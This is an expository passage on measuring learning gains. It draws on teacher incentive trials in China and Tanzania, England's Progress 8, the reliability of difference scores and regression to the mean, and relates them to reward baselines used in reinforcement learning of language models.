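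Suppose teacher X's pupils all start at 85 and finish at 84, while teacher Y's all start at 40 and finish at 62. X ranks first on average final score (84 to 62), but Y ranks first on average gain (+22 to −1). Pay for percentile compares pupils with others who started at the same score. If pupils who start at 85 usually finish at 82, and those who start at 40 usually finish at 65, then X's pupils did better than their peers and Y's did worse, so X ranks first. If X's pupils had finished at 80, X would still have ranked first on average final score, but both teachers would have ranked below the middle under pay for percentile.

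### The trial in western China

In *Pay by Design*, Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2015) tested all three rules on sixth-grade mathematics teachers in 216 rural primary schools in poor counties of Shaanxi and Gansu provinces. They randomly chose 52 schools as a control group. They scored teachers by the class's average score at the end of the year (levels) in 54 schools, by its average gain over the year (gains) in 56, and by pay for percentile in the other 54.

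The payment rule was the same in all three groups. Teachers competed in a tournament against teachers in other schools, and each percentile place was worth the same amount of money, so there was no cutoff to aim at. The researchers also randomized the size of the prizes, with a top bonus of 3,500 yuan (about a month's salary) in some schools and 7,000 yuan in others. Such a tournament has a fixed budget and protects teachers from bad luck that affects everyone, such as a difficult exam. Loyalka and colleagues note that it may work less well when competitors differ greatly in ability and are not matched with similar opponents.

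Pay for percentile raised pupils' scores by 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control group, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 55th or 56th. The levels and gains schemes had no significant effect on average, and little effect on strong or weak pupils separately. Under pay for percentile, pupils gained similar amounts wherever they started in the class. Their teachers covered more of the curriculum, including more advanced material, and the pupils answered more of the difficult exam questions correctly. These effect sizes come from the working paper, marked as preliminary. Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2019) report the same ordering of the three schemes and the same broad gains within classes in the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Labor Economics*.

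Pay for percentile had a larger effect with the larger prizes and no significant effect with the smaller ones. Doubling the prizes did not make incentives based on levels or gains effective. Loyalka and colleagues treat these results as suggestive because the comparison divides each group of schools in two.

One possible explanation is that the three rules paid different amounts for the same work. Suppose class averages have a standard deviation of 10 points across all classes, mostly because schools enroll different pupils, but only 4 points among classes with similar starting scores. A middle-ranked teacher who raises the class average by 2 points climbs about 8 percentile places when ranked against all classes and 19 when ranked against similar ones. At 70 yuan a place, the same effort earns 560 yuan or 1,330. This could explain why rewarding levels failed. It explains less well why rewarding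 gains failed, because subtracting the starting score also removes much of the difference in enrollment. Rewarding gains may have failed because the difference between two test scores is noisy, or because pupils with different starting scores usually gain different amounts.

### The trial in Tanzania

Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, in *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, report what looks like the opposite result. They randomly assigned a nationally representative sample of 180 public primary schools to a control group, a pay-for-percentile group or a levels group, with 60 schools in each. The levels scheme paid teachers for each skill each pupil mastered, from basic ones such as recognizing numbers to harder ones such as multiplication. Both schemes had the same budget per pupil, and the average bonus was about half a month's pay.

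The researchers gave two sets of tests. One determined the bonuses. The other, which they gave to a sample of pupils for research purposes, affected nobody's pay. After two years, the effects in standard deviations, compared with the control group, were:

| Test | Levels | Pay for percentile | Difference between the schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined bonuses | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.096 (p = 0.097) |
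| No effect on pay | 0.095 | 0.041 (not significant) | 0.053 (p = 0.27) |

The p-values give the probability of a difference at least this large if the two schemes were equally good. Neither is below the customary 0.05, so the trial supports the claim that levels did at least as well as pay for percentile, but is weaker evidence that levels did better. Levels was more cost-effective because it was cheaper to run, requiring one test a year and no system for linking each pupil's results over time.

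Economic theory had favored pay for percentile, partly because proficiency thresholds can encourage teachers to neglect some pupils. In the second year, however, Mbiti and colleagues found similar gains in every fifth of the distribution of starting scores under both schemes. The proficiency scheme's several thresholds seem to have given teachers a reason to work with pupils at every level. Science results did not suffer, although teachers earned no bonus for them.

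The effects on the test that determined pay were more than twice as large as those on the other test. Mbiti and colleagues think pupils probably tried harder on the test that determined pay, since the two tests had similar content. Anyone who evaluated the schemes only by that test would have greatly overestimated how much more the pupils learned.

### Why the two trials can both be right

"Levels" meant different things in the two countries.

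| | China | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|
| What levels measured | The class's average score | The skills each pupil had mastered |
| How a teacher earned more | By overtaking other teachers | By getting another pupil past another threshold |
| Help for teachers of weak pupils | None | Easy thresholds as well as hard ones |
| Pupils | Sixth grade, mathematics | Grades 1 to 3, several subjects |

Teachers in the Chinese trial's levels group competed on raw scores against teachers whose pupils might have started far ahead. The result is evidence against ranking teachers without accounting for where their pupils started. The trial did not test fixed standards, because no teacher could earn a bonus by reaching one.

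The Tanzanian scheme was not purely absolute either. Teachers knew which skills their pupils had to master, but the payment for each pass depended on results across all the schools, because a fixed fund for each skill was divided by the number of pupils who passed it. With a fund of 1,000, each pass is worth 10 if 100 pupils pass and 50 if only 20 do. One teacher's results barely affected the payment, so teachers had little to gain from another teacher's pupils failing.

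The main estimates for pay for percentile, the one scheme the trials had in common, are similar, at 0.13 to 0.15 in China and 0.13 in Tanzania. But the effect in China was not significant with the smaller prizes, which averaged about half a month's salary, much like Tanzania's. Results elsewhere are also mixed. Mbiti and colleagues cite a trial in Rwanda in which pay for percentile improved learning and one in Uganda in which it had no effect, except among top pupils in schools with textbooks. They also cite a meta-analysis of US schemes in which tournaments did better than other designs.

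Teachers' understanding may account for some of the variation. The Tanzanian team used scripts and examples to explain both schemes, and teachers understood them. Even so, teachers on pay for percentile expected bonuses 18% lower than teachers on levels did, which may have reduced their effort. A reinforcement learner doesn't need to understand or expect anything for its reward to work, so this advantage of clear thresholds may not carry over to AI. The advantage of having several thresholds might carry over, because partial credit lets an overseer distinguish between attempts that all fail the final test.

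Both trials paid teachers, whereas an AI overseer rewards the learner itself. Loyalka and colleagues cite an experiment in Mexico that compared paying teachers, students, or students, teachers and administrators together. Teachers gained money when pupils moved up proficiency levels and lost money when they slipped back, much as an improvement reward should work if losses are to count. Paying teachers alone had no significant effect. That experiment varied who received the money. A closer test of an AI overseer's choice would pay all the pupils and randomly vary whether their results were judged against their own past results, matched classmates or a pass mark.

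### Tests on language models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of experiment on language models in *Thinking Outside the Box*. They wanted models to follow helpful plans and override misleading ones. They fine-tuned two models on tasks that came with misleading plans, then continued training with one of two rewards. The outcome reward was the task score, which was 1 or 0 for a mathematics answer and a number from 0 to 1 in WebShop, a simulated online store. The relative reward was the model's score with the misleading plan minus its average score over eight attempts at the same task with no plan. If the model solves a problem in six of the eight attempts without a plan, a right answer with the misleading plan earns +0.25 and a wrong one earns −0.75.

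| Plan given in the test | Mathematics, outcome reward | Mathematics, relative reward | WebShop, outcome reward | WebShop, relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Helpful | 80.0% | 80.0% | 34.8% | 34.0% |
| Misleading | 56.7% | 60.0% | 30.8% | 31.4% |

Neither reward gave consistently better results. The mathematics test, the 2026 AIME, a US competition, has 30 problems, so each 3.3-point gap in those columns is one problem. WebShop has 500 test tasks, and the largest gap there, 2.4 points, is 12 tasks. On mathematics with a misleading plan, the fine-tuned model scored 66.7% before reinforcement learning, and its score fell after training with either reward. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on misleading plans mattered more than the choice between the two rewards.

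The proof about baselines gives a reason to expect a near tie, because the average without a plan is the same for every attempt at a task during each update. The outcome version also subtracts an average, since it uses GRPO. The experiment therefore compares two baselines, one of them combined with division by the standard deviation. It doesn't compare a model whose goal is quality with one whose goal is improvement. The relative version also needs eight extra attempts per task.

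In another experiment, Song and colleagues compared the two baselines for their method, which trains a model to give its revised answer on the first attempt. On logic puzzles and mathematics problems, using a model with 8 billion parameters, subtracting the average score of the first answers worked considerably better than subtracting the average score of the revisions. Imitating the correct revisions with no baseline did worse than either.

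The two experiments differ in what the model can learn from successful attempts. In Song and colleagues' method, a critique guides the revisions. Even when all the revisions are right, they contain something the model does not yet do unaided, and it can learn this only if the baseline is the first-answer average. Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for what it could already do in the same situation with the same plan, so an outside baseline was less useful.

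Niu and colleagues compared scores with ranks in a writing task. They took two existing reward models, which score each answer separately, and converted the scores within each group into ranks. Results on a writing benchmark rose from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other. When they used their own judge, which reads several answers side by side and ranks them, the result was 81.3. Most of the improvement therefore came with the new judge rather than with the conversion of existing scores into ranks. In mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.9 with a bonus for rank and 62.9 with GRPO, but this difference is harder to interpret because the version with the bonus also had the extra judge and a preference for short answers.

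### When every attempt gets the same score

A group average is useless as a baseline if all the attempts in the group get the same score. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, they all succeed with probability pᴺ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that the group teaches the model nothing is the sum:

P(no signal) = pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
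|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 80% | 16.8% | 2.8% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

Questions that the model rarely solves waste just as many groups, so a 5% success rate wastes 66.3% of groups of eight, the same as a 95% rate. As a model improves, more of its questions move into the lower rows of the table. In one of Niu and colleagues' training runs, the share of questions with mixed results fell below 40% in the later stages.

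Larger groups make a given question more likely to produce a signal, but they do not reduce the number of attempts needed for each signal. At a 95% success rate, the model needs about 24 attempts for each useful group in groups of eight, and about 29 in groups of sixteen. Some developers avoid the problem by selecting which questions to use. Wang and colleagues kept only mathematics problems that their fine-tuned model solved between one and fifteen times in sixteen attempts. This rule and earlier quality checks reduced 2,060 source problems to 111. Niu and colleagues point out that filtering out unanimous groups during training, as DAPO does, takes extra computation, while predicting which questions to skip may discard useful ones.

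Niu and colleagues' own solution is to break ties. One version of their method adds up to 0.1 to the pass/fail score according to an answer's rank, so a right answer still outscores a wrong one, but two right answers can get different scores. Once every answer in a group is right, their ranking favors shorter answers first, then those the judge prefers. The model therefore keeps changing on questions it has already mastered, and the overseer must be confident that brevity and the judge's preferences are worth learning. Where a program can check the work, partial credit may be a safer way to separate the attempts.

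Comparing answers with a frozen reference model's average also gives non-zero scores when a group's answers are all right or all wrong. If the reference model averages 0.25 on a question, eight right answers each score +0.75 and eight wrong ones each score −0.25. The overseer can then distinguish a question the model has mastered from one it always fails, whereas comparing with the group average gives both the same score. This helps in deciding what to train on next, but it doesn't teach the model to answer the question it always fails. The penalties push the model away from each wrong answer it tries, and over many attempts these changes cancel out. To make progress, the model needs at least one success, a hint or an easier version of the task.

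### When the baseline is missing

A comparison also depends on data that may not exist. England's Progress 8 measures pupils' progress from the Key Stage 2 tests at age 11 to their GCSEs. The government cancelled the Key Stage 2 tests in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, and the pupils who missed them took their GCSEs in 2025 and 2026. According to the Department for Education's *Secondary accountability measures*, the Department cannot calculate Progress 8 for either of those years and will not replace it. There were already no scores for 2020 and 2021, when pupils did not sit GCSE exams. Two years of disruption removed four years of scores because each score needs two tests taken five years apart.

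Schools still receive an attainment score, Attainment 8, which adds up a pupil's results across eight subject slots without adjusting for the pupil's starting point. Kenney (2026), in *9 things we learned from 2026 key stage 4 data*, reports that Attainment 8 is again the main measure in the league tables and that grammar schools, which select pupils by an entrance exam, again dominate the top. FFT Education Datalab's *Making sense of school performance data in 2025* (2025) acknowledges that Progress 8 has flaws but calls it a fairer way to compare schools than attainment alone.

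The obvious substitute was an older baseline, the tests the same pupils had taken at age 7. The University of Bristol's *Progress 8 cannot be calculated for 2025 and 2026* describes a trial by George Leckie and Lucy Prior, who used this baseline to recalculate the 2019 scores, for which both sets of earlier tests were available. A third of schools moved to a different performance band, and a fifth moved by 500 or more places in the national table. The share of schools rated "well below average" doubled from 5% to 10%, as did the share rated "well above average". The new scores also covered nine years of progress, only five of them in secondary school, so secondary schools got credit or blame for the work of primary schools. Leckie and Prior recommended publishing nothing for the two years.

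Schools Week's *No school progress measure for next two years* reports that progress scores should return for pupils who take GCSEs in 2027. The scores may not stay comparable for long, because the government has proposed a reformed Progress 8 that would first apply to GCSEs taken in 2029 (Schools Week, *DfE ignores Francis review and proposes sweeping progress 8 reform*). On November 30, 2026, the government confirmed its updated plans, which include further changes to the secondary league tables (Schools Week, *Curriculum and assessment reforms*, 2026).

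A peer comparison can fail if the membership of the groups changes, even when both groups' scores are known. Kenney reports that in 2026 the gap in GCSE attainment between poorer pupils and their classmates narrowed by the most since before the pandemic. But experts warned that transitional arrangements after a welfare benefits reform made it impossible to tell whether the improvement was real.

AI developers can often recover a lost baseline. If a pupil misses a test at 11, a school cannot later measure what he or she knew at that age, but a developer who has saved last year's model can run it on today's test and compare it with the current one. If the judge has changed, the new judge can score both models' answers. This works only while the developer still has the old model. If an outside company provided the reference model and has since withdrawn it, the developer has only the old scores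 on the old test.

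## Measuring improvement reliably

Even when both scores exist, comparing them can mislead, because every test score contains some error and the difference between two scores contains the errors of both. How much this matters depends on the question, since the same data can give a precise estimate of how much a group improved but be nearly useless for deciding which members improved most.

### Why a difference carries two errors

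Test theory treats a score as the sum of a true score, which is what a learner would average over many equivalent tests, and an error, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. If the earlier score is T₁ + e₁ and the later one is T₂ + e₂, then

gain = (T₂ − T₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

When the errors in the two test scores are unrelated, their variances add, even though the scores are subtracted. Bad luck on the first test raises the measured gain just as much as good luck on the second.

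Take a test on which scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and so a variance of 100. If its reliability is 0.90, real differences between learners account for 90 of the 100 and error for the other 10. The gain between two such tests has an error variance of 20, or a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Learner A, who rose from 40 to 60, therefore has a gain of 20 with a 95% interval from about 11 to 29. The interval for learner B, who scored 85 twice, runs from about −9 to +9. (Both intervals leave out the tendency of extreme scores to drift back, which the next section covers.)

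Subtraction also removes much of the real variation. Learners who know more than their classmates in autumn usually still do in spring, and that lasting advantage cancels. What remains is the variation in how much each learner grew, which may be small. If both tests have the same variance, the result is

reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

where the correlation is between the earlier and later scores. For two tests with reliability 0.90 and variance 100:

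| Correlation between the tests | Variance of the gains | Part due to error | Part due to real differences in growth | Reliability of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 0.88 | 24 | 20 | 4 | 0.17 |

The error is the same in every row. Reliability falls because learners who keep almost the same order from one test to the next must have grown by similar amounts, so there is little difference between their gains to rank.

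### The dispute over gain scores

For decades, textbooks took low figures like these as a reason to avoid gain scores. Cronbach and Furby (1970) made the best-known case in *How We Should Measure "Change"*. They objected that a raw gain is systematically related to the errors in the scores, and they suggested alternatives for the purposes researchers had in mind. To compare two teaching methods, researchers could compare the final scores, adjusted for the earlier ones. To pick out individuals for help or special opportunities, they could look for people who did much better or worse than all the earlier information predicted, though even then luck is very hard to rule out. Cronbach and Furby concluded that people who ask about gains would usually do better to ask a different question.

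Cronbach and Furby also doubted that two scores on the same test always measure the same ability. When people practice a new physical coordination task, their early scores depend partly on how fast they understand the instructions, while their later scores depend more on coordination. Bright subjects finish the intellectual part early, so slower subjects may gain more in the next stage. Similarly, a coding assistant's success rate could rise from 20% to 40% because it learned the required output format, then from 40% to 60% because it got better at finding bugs.

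David Rogosa and John Willett replied in 1983 with a short paper that, by Willett's summary, uses algebra and a worked example to dispute the "standard myth" that difference scores are always unreliable. Williams and Zimmerman, in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, explain that the textbook figures are based on the assumption that scores are equally spread out on both tests. When the two tests are equally reliable, this is the least favorable case for the reliability of the gain. But beginners often bunch together at the bottom of a pretest and spread out as they learn. If the standard deviation in the example above were 5 on the first test and 10 on the second, with the reliabilities still at 0.90 and the correlation at 0.80, the reliability of the gain would be 0.72 instead of 0.50. Errors may also be related, for instance when the same distraction affects both tests. The shared error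 then cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the usual formula understates the gain's reliability.

Williams and Zimmerman concede that many gain scores are unreliable, but they argue that nobody can conclude a score is unreliable just because it is a difference between two scores. *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change*, which analyzes four trials of digital mental health treatments, includes an example that supports them. In one group, a questionnaire on rumination had reliabilities of 0.94 before treatment and 0.95 after. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.55, because people had changed by different amounts. The equal-variance formula gives a reliability of 0.88 for the simple difference, and the trial's own measure, which adjusts for the starting score, reached 0.90.

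In *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, Mohiyeddini (2026) accepts that differences can be reliable but argues that they are least reliable under the conditions careful evaluators try to create: a stable, well-tested instrument, two measurements close together, and people who change only modestly. He adds that most published evaluations that use differences do not report the figures a reader would need to check this. An overseer who compares versions of a model saved a day apart faces much the same problem, since the versions may hardly differ in how much they have improved.

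Much of the disagreement disappears once the purpose of the measurement is clear. Imagine 100 learners who all truly gain exactly 10 points on the test described above. Their measured gains have a standard deviation of 4.5, all of it error, so the reliability of the gain is zero and a ranking by gain is random. But the average of the 100 gains has a standard error of only 0.45, so the 95% interval for the average improvement runs from about 9.1 to 10.9. Cronbach and Furby themselves describe the difference between the average scores before and after training as the best available estimate of average true change. Collins (1996) goes further in *Is reliability obsolete?*, a commentary on Williams and Zimmerman's article, and questions whether the traditional idea of reliability is relevant to measuring change at all. Reliability is relevant to an overseer who wants to know which learner or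 method improved most, but the standard error of the average matters more for finding out whether training worked on average.

Student growth percentiles have the same problem, because an error in the earlier score makes the expected later score wrong too. If both tests are measured in standard deviations and correlate at 0.80, a pupil's conditional growth is the later score minus 0.8 times the earlier one. Its variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If each test has a reliability of 0.90, error contributes 0.1 + 0.8² × 0.1 = 0.164 of the 0.36, so the reliability of conditional growth is about 0.54, hardly better than the 0.50 of the simple gain. If scores follow a bell curve, a pupil of average attainment who makes exactly average progress would get a growth percentile below 25 or above 75 about one time in three. Averaging over many pupils reduces this error by an amount that depends on the size of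 the school.

### Small schools, volatile gains

In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, Kane and Staiger examined the statistics behind school rewards. Most of the variation in test scores is between pupils in the same school, and only 10% to 15% is between schools. A few unusually able or disruptive children can therefore change a small school's average score considerably. For a school with 69 pupils per grade, the median for US elementary schools at the time, the 95% interval for its average score ran from about the 25th to the 75th percentile of schools that size.

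Kane and Staiger used fourth-grade mathematics results from North Carolina to separate lasting differences between schools from temporary ones. Schools' average scores one year apart had a correlation of 0.77, and their average gains had a correlation of 0.41. Over longer intervals, the correlations fell by only about 10% a year for scores and 20% a year for gains. If this gradual decline were the only source of change, the one-year correlations would have been about 0.9 and 0.8. They attribute the shortfall to temporary factors, which they estimate account for about 13% of the variation between schools in average scores and 39% of the variation in average gains.

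They repeated the calculation for schools of different sizes and added a third measure, the yearly change in a school's average score, which compares this year's fourth graders with last year's.

| Measure | Temporary share, smallest fifth of schools | Temporary share, largest fifth of schools |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 27% | 13% |
| Average gain of the same pupils | 56% | 34% |
| Yearly change in the average score | over 80% | over 60% |

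Average scores are the most stable measure in this table, but they are not necessarily fair. Kane and Staiger note that a school's average may be stable because the school draws the same kinds of pupils every year, not because its teaching stays the same. Governments that moved from status to growth measures gave up some stability to get closer to measuring the right thing. The yearly change is harder to justify because it is the noisiest of the three and compares different children. No Child Left Behind's "safe harbor" rule relied on a change of this kind.

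Noise of this sort also determines who wins prizes. North Carolina gave awards to the 25 schools with the highest average growth. Over four years, 27.7% of the smallest 10% of elementary schools won at least once, and the smallest schools were 23 times as likely to win as the largest. Small schools were also overrepresented among the worst results. All but one of the elementary schools that received a state assistance team were in the smallest 40%. This can happen even if small schools are no better or worse than large ones, because their averages vary more and so are more likely to land at either end of a ranking.

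If a developer ranks a model's skills by how much they improved last month, and the tests differ in length, the skills with the shortest tests will tend to appear at the top and bottom of the list even if every skill improved equally. For a skill with a success rate near 50%, the difference between two separate 30-question tests has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. With 3,000 questions in each test, the standard error is 1.3 points.

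Kane and Staiger found that a weighted average of several years of a school's results predicted more than twice as much of the variation in later performance as a single year's results did. In most cases, a simple average achieved more than half of that improvement.

A group's gain can be less reliable than a single pupil's, even though it draws on more pupils. Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2025), in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained from Nested Data within a Multivariate Generalizability Theory Framework*, analyzed a 25-item questionnaire that 1,517 pupils in 89 teachers' groups and 32 school districts completed before and after a statewide program. The gain was most reliable for individual pupils, less reliable for teachers' groups (0.58) and least reliable for districts (0.36). Reliability was low for districts partly because a typical district had only two or three groups.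 When the analysis ignored which teacher each pupil had, it counted differences between teachers as differences between districts, which raised the reliability for districts to about 0.71.

The 0.36 is probably too low, because the calculation averages the variation among pupils over only the eight or so in a typical group, while a district's average covers all its groups. Averaging over all the groups, using figures from the journal version of the study (Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough, 2026), gives about 0.50. That is still well below 0.71, so ignoring the teachers exaggerates the reliability.

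### How the time span changes the ranking

More data cannot settle what period a growth score should cover. Soland, Thum and King (2019), in *Reconciling Long-term Education Policy Goals with Short-term School Accountability Models*, followed a group of pupils in a southern US state from second to sixth grade, with tests every fall and spring, and estimated growth at 570 schools. A school's growth within third or fourth grade alone correlated at about 0.10 or less with its growth from the spring of second grade to the spring of sixth. Growth over the first two of those four years correlated with growth over all four at 0.58 in mathematics and 0.56 in reading. Earlier research suggests that when two such measures correlate below 0.90, they will often identify different schools as failing.

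The two-year figures are lower than they may seem, because the two years make up half of the four. If growth in the first and second halves were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between the first half and the whole would be 0.71. For it to be 0.58, the halves would have to correlate at about −0.3, so that schools with high early growth tended to have low growth later. Measurement error can produce this pattern. If a school's fourth-grade scores are too high, its growth looks too large before that test and too small after it. If scores differed only because of measurement error, the correlation between the halves would be −0.5.

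Error may not be the whole explanation. The single-year figures run from fall to spring and leave out the summer, when average scores usually fell, while the longer spans include several summers. Pupils may also learn at different rates at different ages. Soland and colleagues had data from only one state and no family income data for individual pupils, and the tests were low-stakes, so the exact correlations might not hold elsewhere. Still, a designer who cares about where a learner ends up has reason to be careful about rewarding growth over only a small part of the learning period. An AI overseer faces the same question, since it could measure improvement over a hundred updates or over the whole training run.

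### One earlier attempt or the average of several

Because a model can attempt the same question repeatedly, an overseer can make the baseline less noisy by averaging the scores of several earlier attempts. Song and colleagues work out how much this helps when their method scores a revised answer. They compare subtracting the score of the first answer that was revised with subtracting the average score of all the first answers to the question. Under the conditions of the earlier proof, this choice affects only the noise in the updates, not the training goal.

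Call the score of a first answer R₀ and the score of a revision R₁. If the two are unrelated, the variances are:

own first answer: Var(R₁) + Var(R₀)

average of N first answers: Var(R₁) + Var(R₀)/N

A right-or-wrong score with success rate p has variance p(1 − p). If first answers are right 20% of the time and revisions 60%, the first score R₀ has variance 0.16 and the revised score R₁ has variance 0.24. Subtracting the answer's own first score from R₁ gives a variance of 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40. Subtracting the average of eight first scores instead gives 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.26.

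| First answers in the baseline | Variance of the resulting score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.25 |

The variance cannot fall below 0.24, because that much comes from the revision itself. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few attempts, and going from 8 to 16 hardly matters.

A revision builds on the first answer, however, so the two scores may be related. In that case, subtracting the first score removes some of the luck they share, as subtracting a pupil's pretest removes a lasting advantage. The variance with the answer's own first score becomes Var(R₁) + Var(R₀) − 2Cov(R₁, R₀), where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two scores rise and fall together. By Song and colleagues' approximation, the answer's own first score becomes the less noisy baseline when

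Cov(R₁, R₀) > ½ (1 − 1/N) Var(R₀)

They expect this to be rare in their setting because first answers are usually wrong and critiques mainly help when the first answer has failed. This weakens the correlation between the two scores or even makes it negative.

When the ranking reverses is easier to see if revision never spoils a right answer. The answer's own first score is then less noisy only if the critique repairs fewer than half of the wrong answers. Suppose first answers are right 50% of the time and revisions 60%, so that critiques repair one wrong answer in five. Subtracting the answer's own first score gives a variance of 0.09, and subtracting the average of eight gives about 0.22. If critiques raise success from 20% to 60%, they repair exactly half of the wrong answers, and both methods give 0.24. (These figures allow for the fact that the average includes the answer's own first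 score, which Song and colleagues' approximation leaves out.)

Less noise does not always mean more learning. In the example with a variance of 0.09, nine revisions in ten score zero because the first answer and the revision were both right or both wrong. Song and colleagues object that this discards useful successes. A model that usually fails a question could learn from a clean, correct revision even if its first answer also happened to be right. With the average as the baseline, that revision still earns a positive score. They also point out that when nearly all first answers are wrong, subtracting their scores changes almost nothing, so the model is left with raw scores and their extra noise.

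### Measuring a model's improvement in practice

The simplest way to reduce noise is to repeat the measurement, but measuring a difference takes more attempts than measuring a single success rate. For a model that succeeds about half the time, estimating its success rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 independent attempts. Estimating the difference between two versions to the same precision takes about 770 attempts from each, four times as many in all. Using a frozen reference model can reduce the number of new attempts needed, since the overseer can measure it thoroughly once and reuse the result.

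The attempts also need to cover enough questions. As with the pupils who shared teachers, a thousand attempts at ten questions provide fewer than a thousand independent pieces of evidence about the model's general ability. If the true improvement varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points, a ten-question test has a standard error of at least 6.3 points, however often the model answers each question. With 400 questions, that minimum falls to 1 point.

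Testing both versions of a model on the same questions removes another source of error, because neither version gets an easier test. Suppose an old model answers 60% of 500 questions correctly and a new one 64%. If each had its own random set of 500 questions, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from about −2 to +10 points. Now suppose both answered the same 500 questions. The new model got 35 right that the old one had missed, and the old one got 15 right that the new one missed. The improvement is still 4 points, but the interval narrows to about 1 to 7, because the 450 questions on which they had the same result no longer add noise. This works only if the questions stay out of the training data, since the new model may otherwise have learned the answers rather than the skill.

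An overseer who has several attempts from each version of a model should average each version's scores before subtracting. The order doesn't affect a plain average difference, but it matters when the rule treats gains and losses differently. Suppose both versions succeed half the time. If the overseer pairs single attempts and counts only gains, a quarter of the pairs show a gain of 1, so the model appears to have improved by 0.25. If the overseer first averages 100 attempts from each version and then counts any gain, the false improvement is only about 0.03 on average.

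Finally, the difference needs its own interval. Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues cite the professional standards for educational testing, which require reporting the reliability of differences whenever people interpret and act on them. Comparing the two versions' separate intervals is a poor substitute because it ignores the precision gained by testing both on the same questions. In the example with the same 500 questions, each version's success rate has an interval of about 4 points either way, so the two intervals overlap, although the interval for the difference excludes zero. If the interval for the difference includes zero, as with −2 to +10, the model may still have improved a lot, and the overseer needs more questions before deciding whether to keep the change.

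## Separating improvement from regression to the mean

Noise makes measured gains less precise. It also creates a bias when an overseer selects learners for their unusually high or low scores, because such scores are partly luck, which usually doesn't repeat. The lowest scorers tend to score higher next time and the highest scorers tend to score lower, even if nobody has learned or forgotten anything.

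### How far an extreme score moves back

For two equivalent tests with no real change between them,

expected retest score = mean + reliability × (score − mean)

If a test has a mean of 50 and a reliability of 0.6, learners who score 70 average 62 on the retest (50 + 0.6 × 20), and learners who score 30 average 38. This happens because, on average, only 60% of a learner's distance from the mean is real and the rest is luck. OnlineStatBook's *Regression Toward the Mean* explains that scores regress on any retest where the two sets of scores correlate at less than 1.

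If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, about 84% of the learners who scored 70 will do worse on the second test. The group's scores don't bunch up around the mean, because other learners get lucky on the second test and replace them at the top. The same pattern appears in reverse, so learners who score 70 on the second test averaged only 62 on the first.

A reward for gain therefore favors learners who were unlucky on the first test. Suppose an overseer rewards the 10% of these learners with the largest gains. They gain 15.7 points on average, although nobody has learned anything. Half of that gain comes from bad luck on the first test and half from good luck on the second.

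More reliable tests reduce regression to the mean. Learner A, who rose from 40 to 60, and learner B, who scored 85 twice, took a test with a reliability of 0.90. If the mean was 65, A's expected retest score was 42.5 and B's was 83. So 2.5 points of A's 20-point gain are probably regression to the mean, and B scored 2 points higher than expected even though B's score didn't change.

### False lessons about praise and criticism

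The same effect can mislead an overseer about which feedback works. In *Quotation* (2012), a passage reprinted in a psychology journal, Daniel Kahneman recalls trying to teach flight instructors that praise promotes learning better than punishment. An experienced instructor objected that cadets he had praised for a clean maneuver usually did worse on the next attempt, while cadets he had screamed at usually did better.

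The instructor had observed the pattern correctly, but it would have appeared even if he had said nothing. To show this, Kahneman had each instructor throw two coins at a target behind his back, with no feedback. Most of those who did best on the first throw did worse on the second, and most of those who did worst improved. In a 1974 article quoted by Decision Science News, Amos Tversky and Kahneman call the instructors' conclusion "erroneous and potentially harmful". An overseer who praises good work and criticizes bad work will tend to see the same pattern, which discourages praise and encourages criticism.

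Paul Schaffner tested this in a 1985 experiment, *Specious Learning About Reward and Punishment*. Participants played a teacher trying to get a pupil to school by 8:30. A computer showed them the pupil's arrival time on each of 15 days, always between 8:20 and 8:40, and each day they could praise the pupil, reprimand him or say nothing. The computer had fixed the arrival times in advance, so the participants could not affect them. Even so, 70% concluded that reprimands worked better than praise.

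Suppose arrival times are spread evenly over those 20 minutes and each day is independent of the last. Late arrivals average 8:35, early ones average 8:25, and the day after either averages 8:30. On average, the pupil seems to improve by five minutes after a reprimand and slip by five minutes after a compliment. A participant who stayed silent after some randomly chosen late arrivals could have discovered that the same improvement followed.

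### Chile's program for low-scoring schools

A government can make the same mistake if it helps its lowest-scoring schools and then measures their recovery. Chile's 900 Schools Program (P-900) gave extra resources to schools whose average test scores fell below a cutoff. Chay, McEwan and Urquiola (2005) show in *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions That Use Test Scores* that temporary noise in those averages led the usual evaluation methods to overstate the program's effect.

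An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose school averages have a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.6, and schools below 40 receive a program that has no effect. Those schools rise by an average of 6.1 points at the next test, while the others fall by an average of 1.2. An evaluator who subtracts one change from the other credits the program with a gain of 7.3 points. The comparison group doesn't prevent this error, because its schools started with higher scores and so regressed downward.

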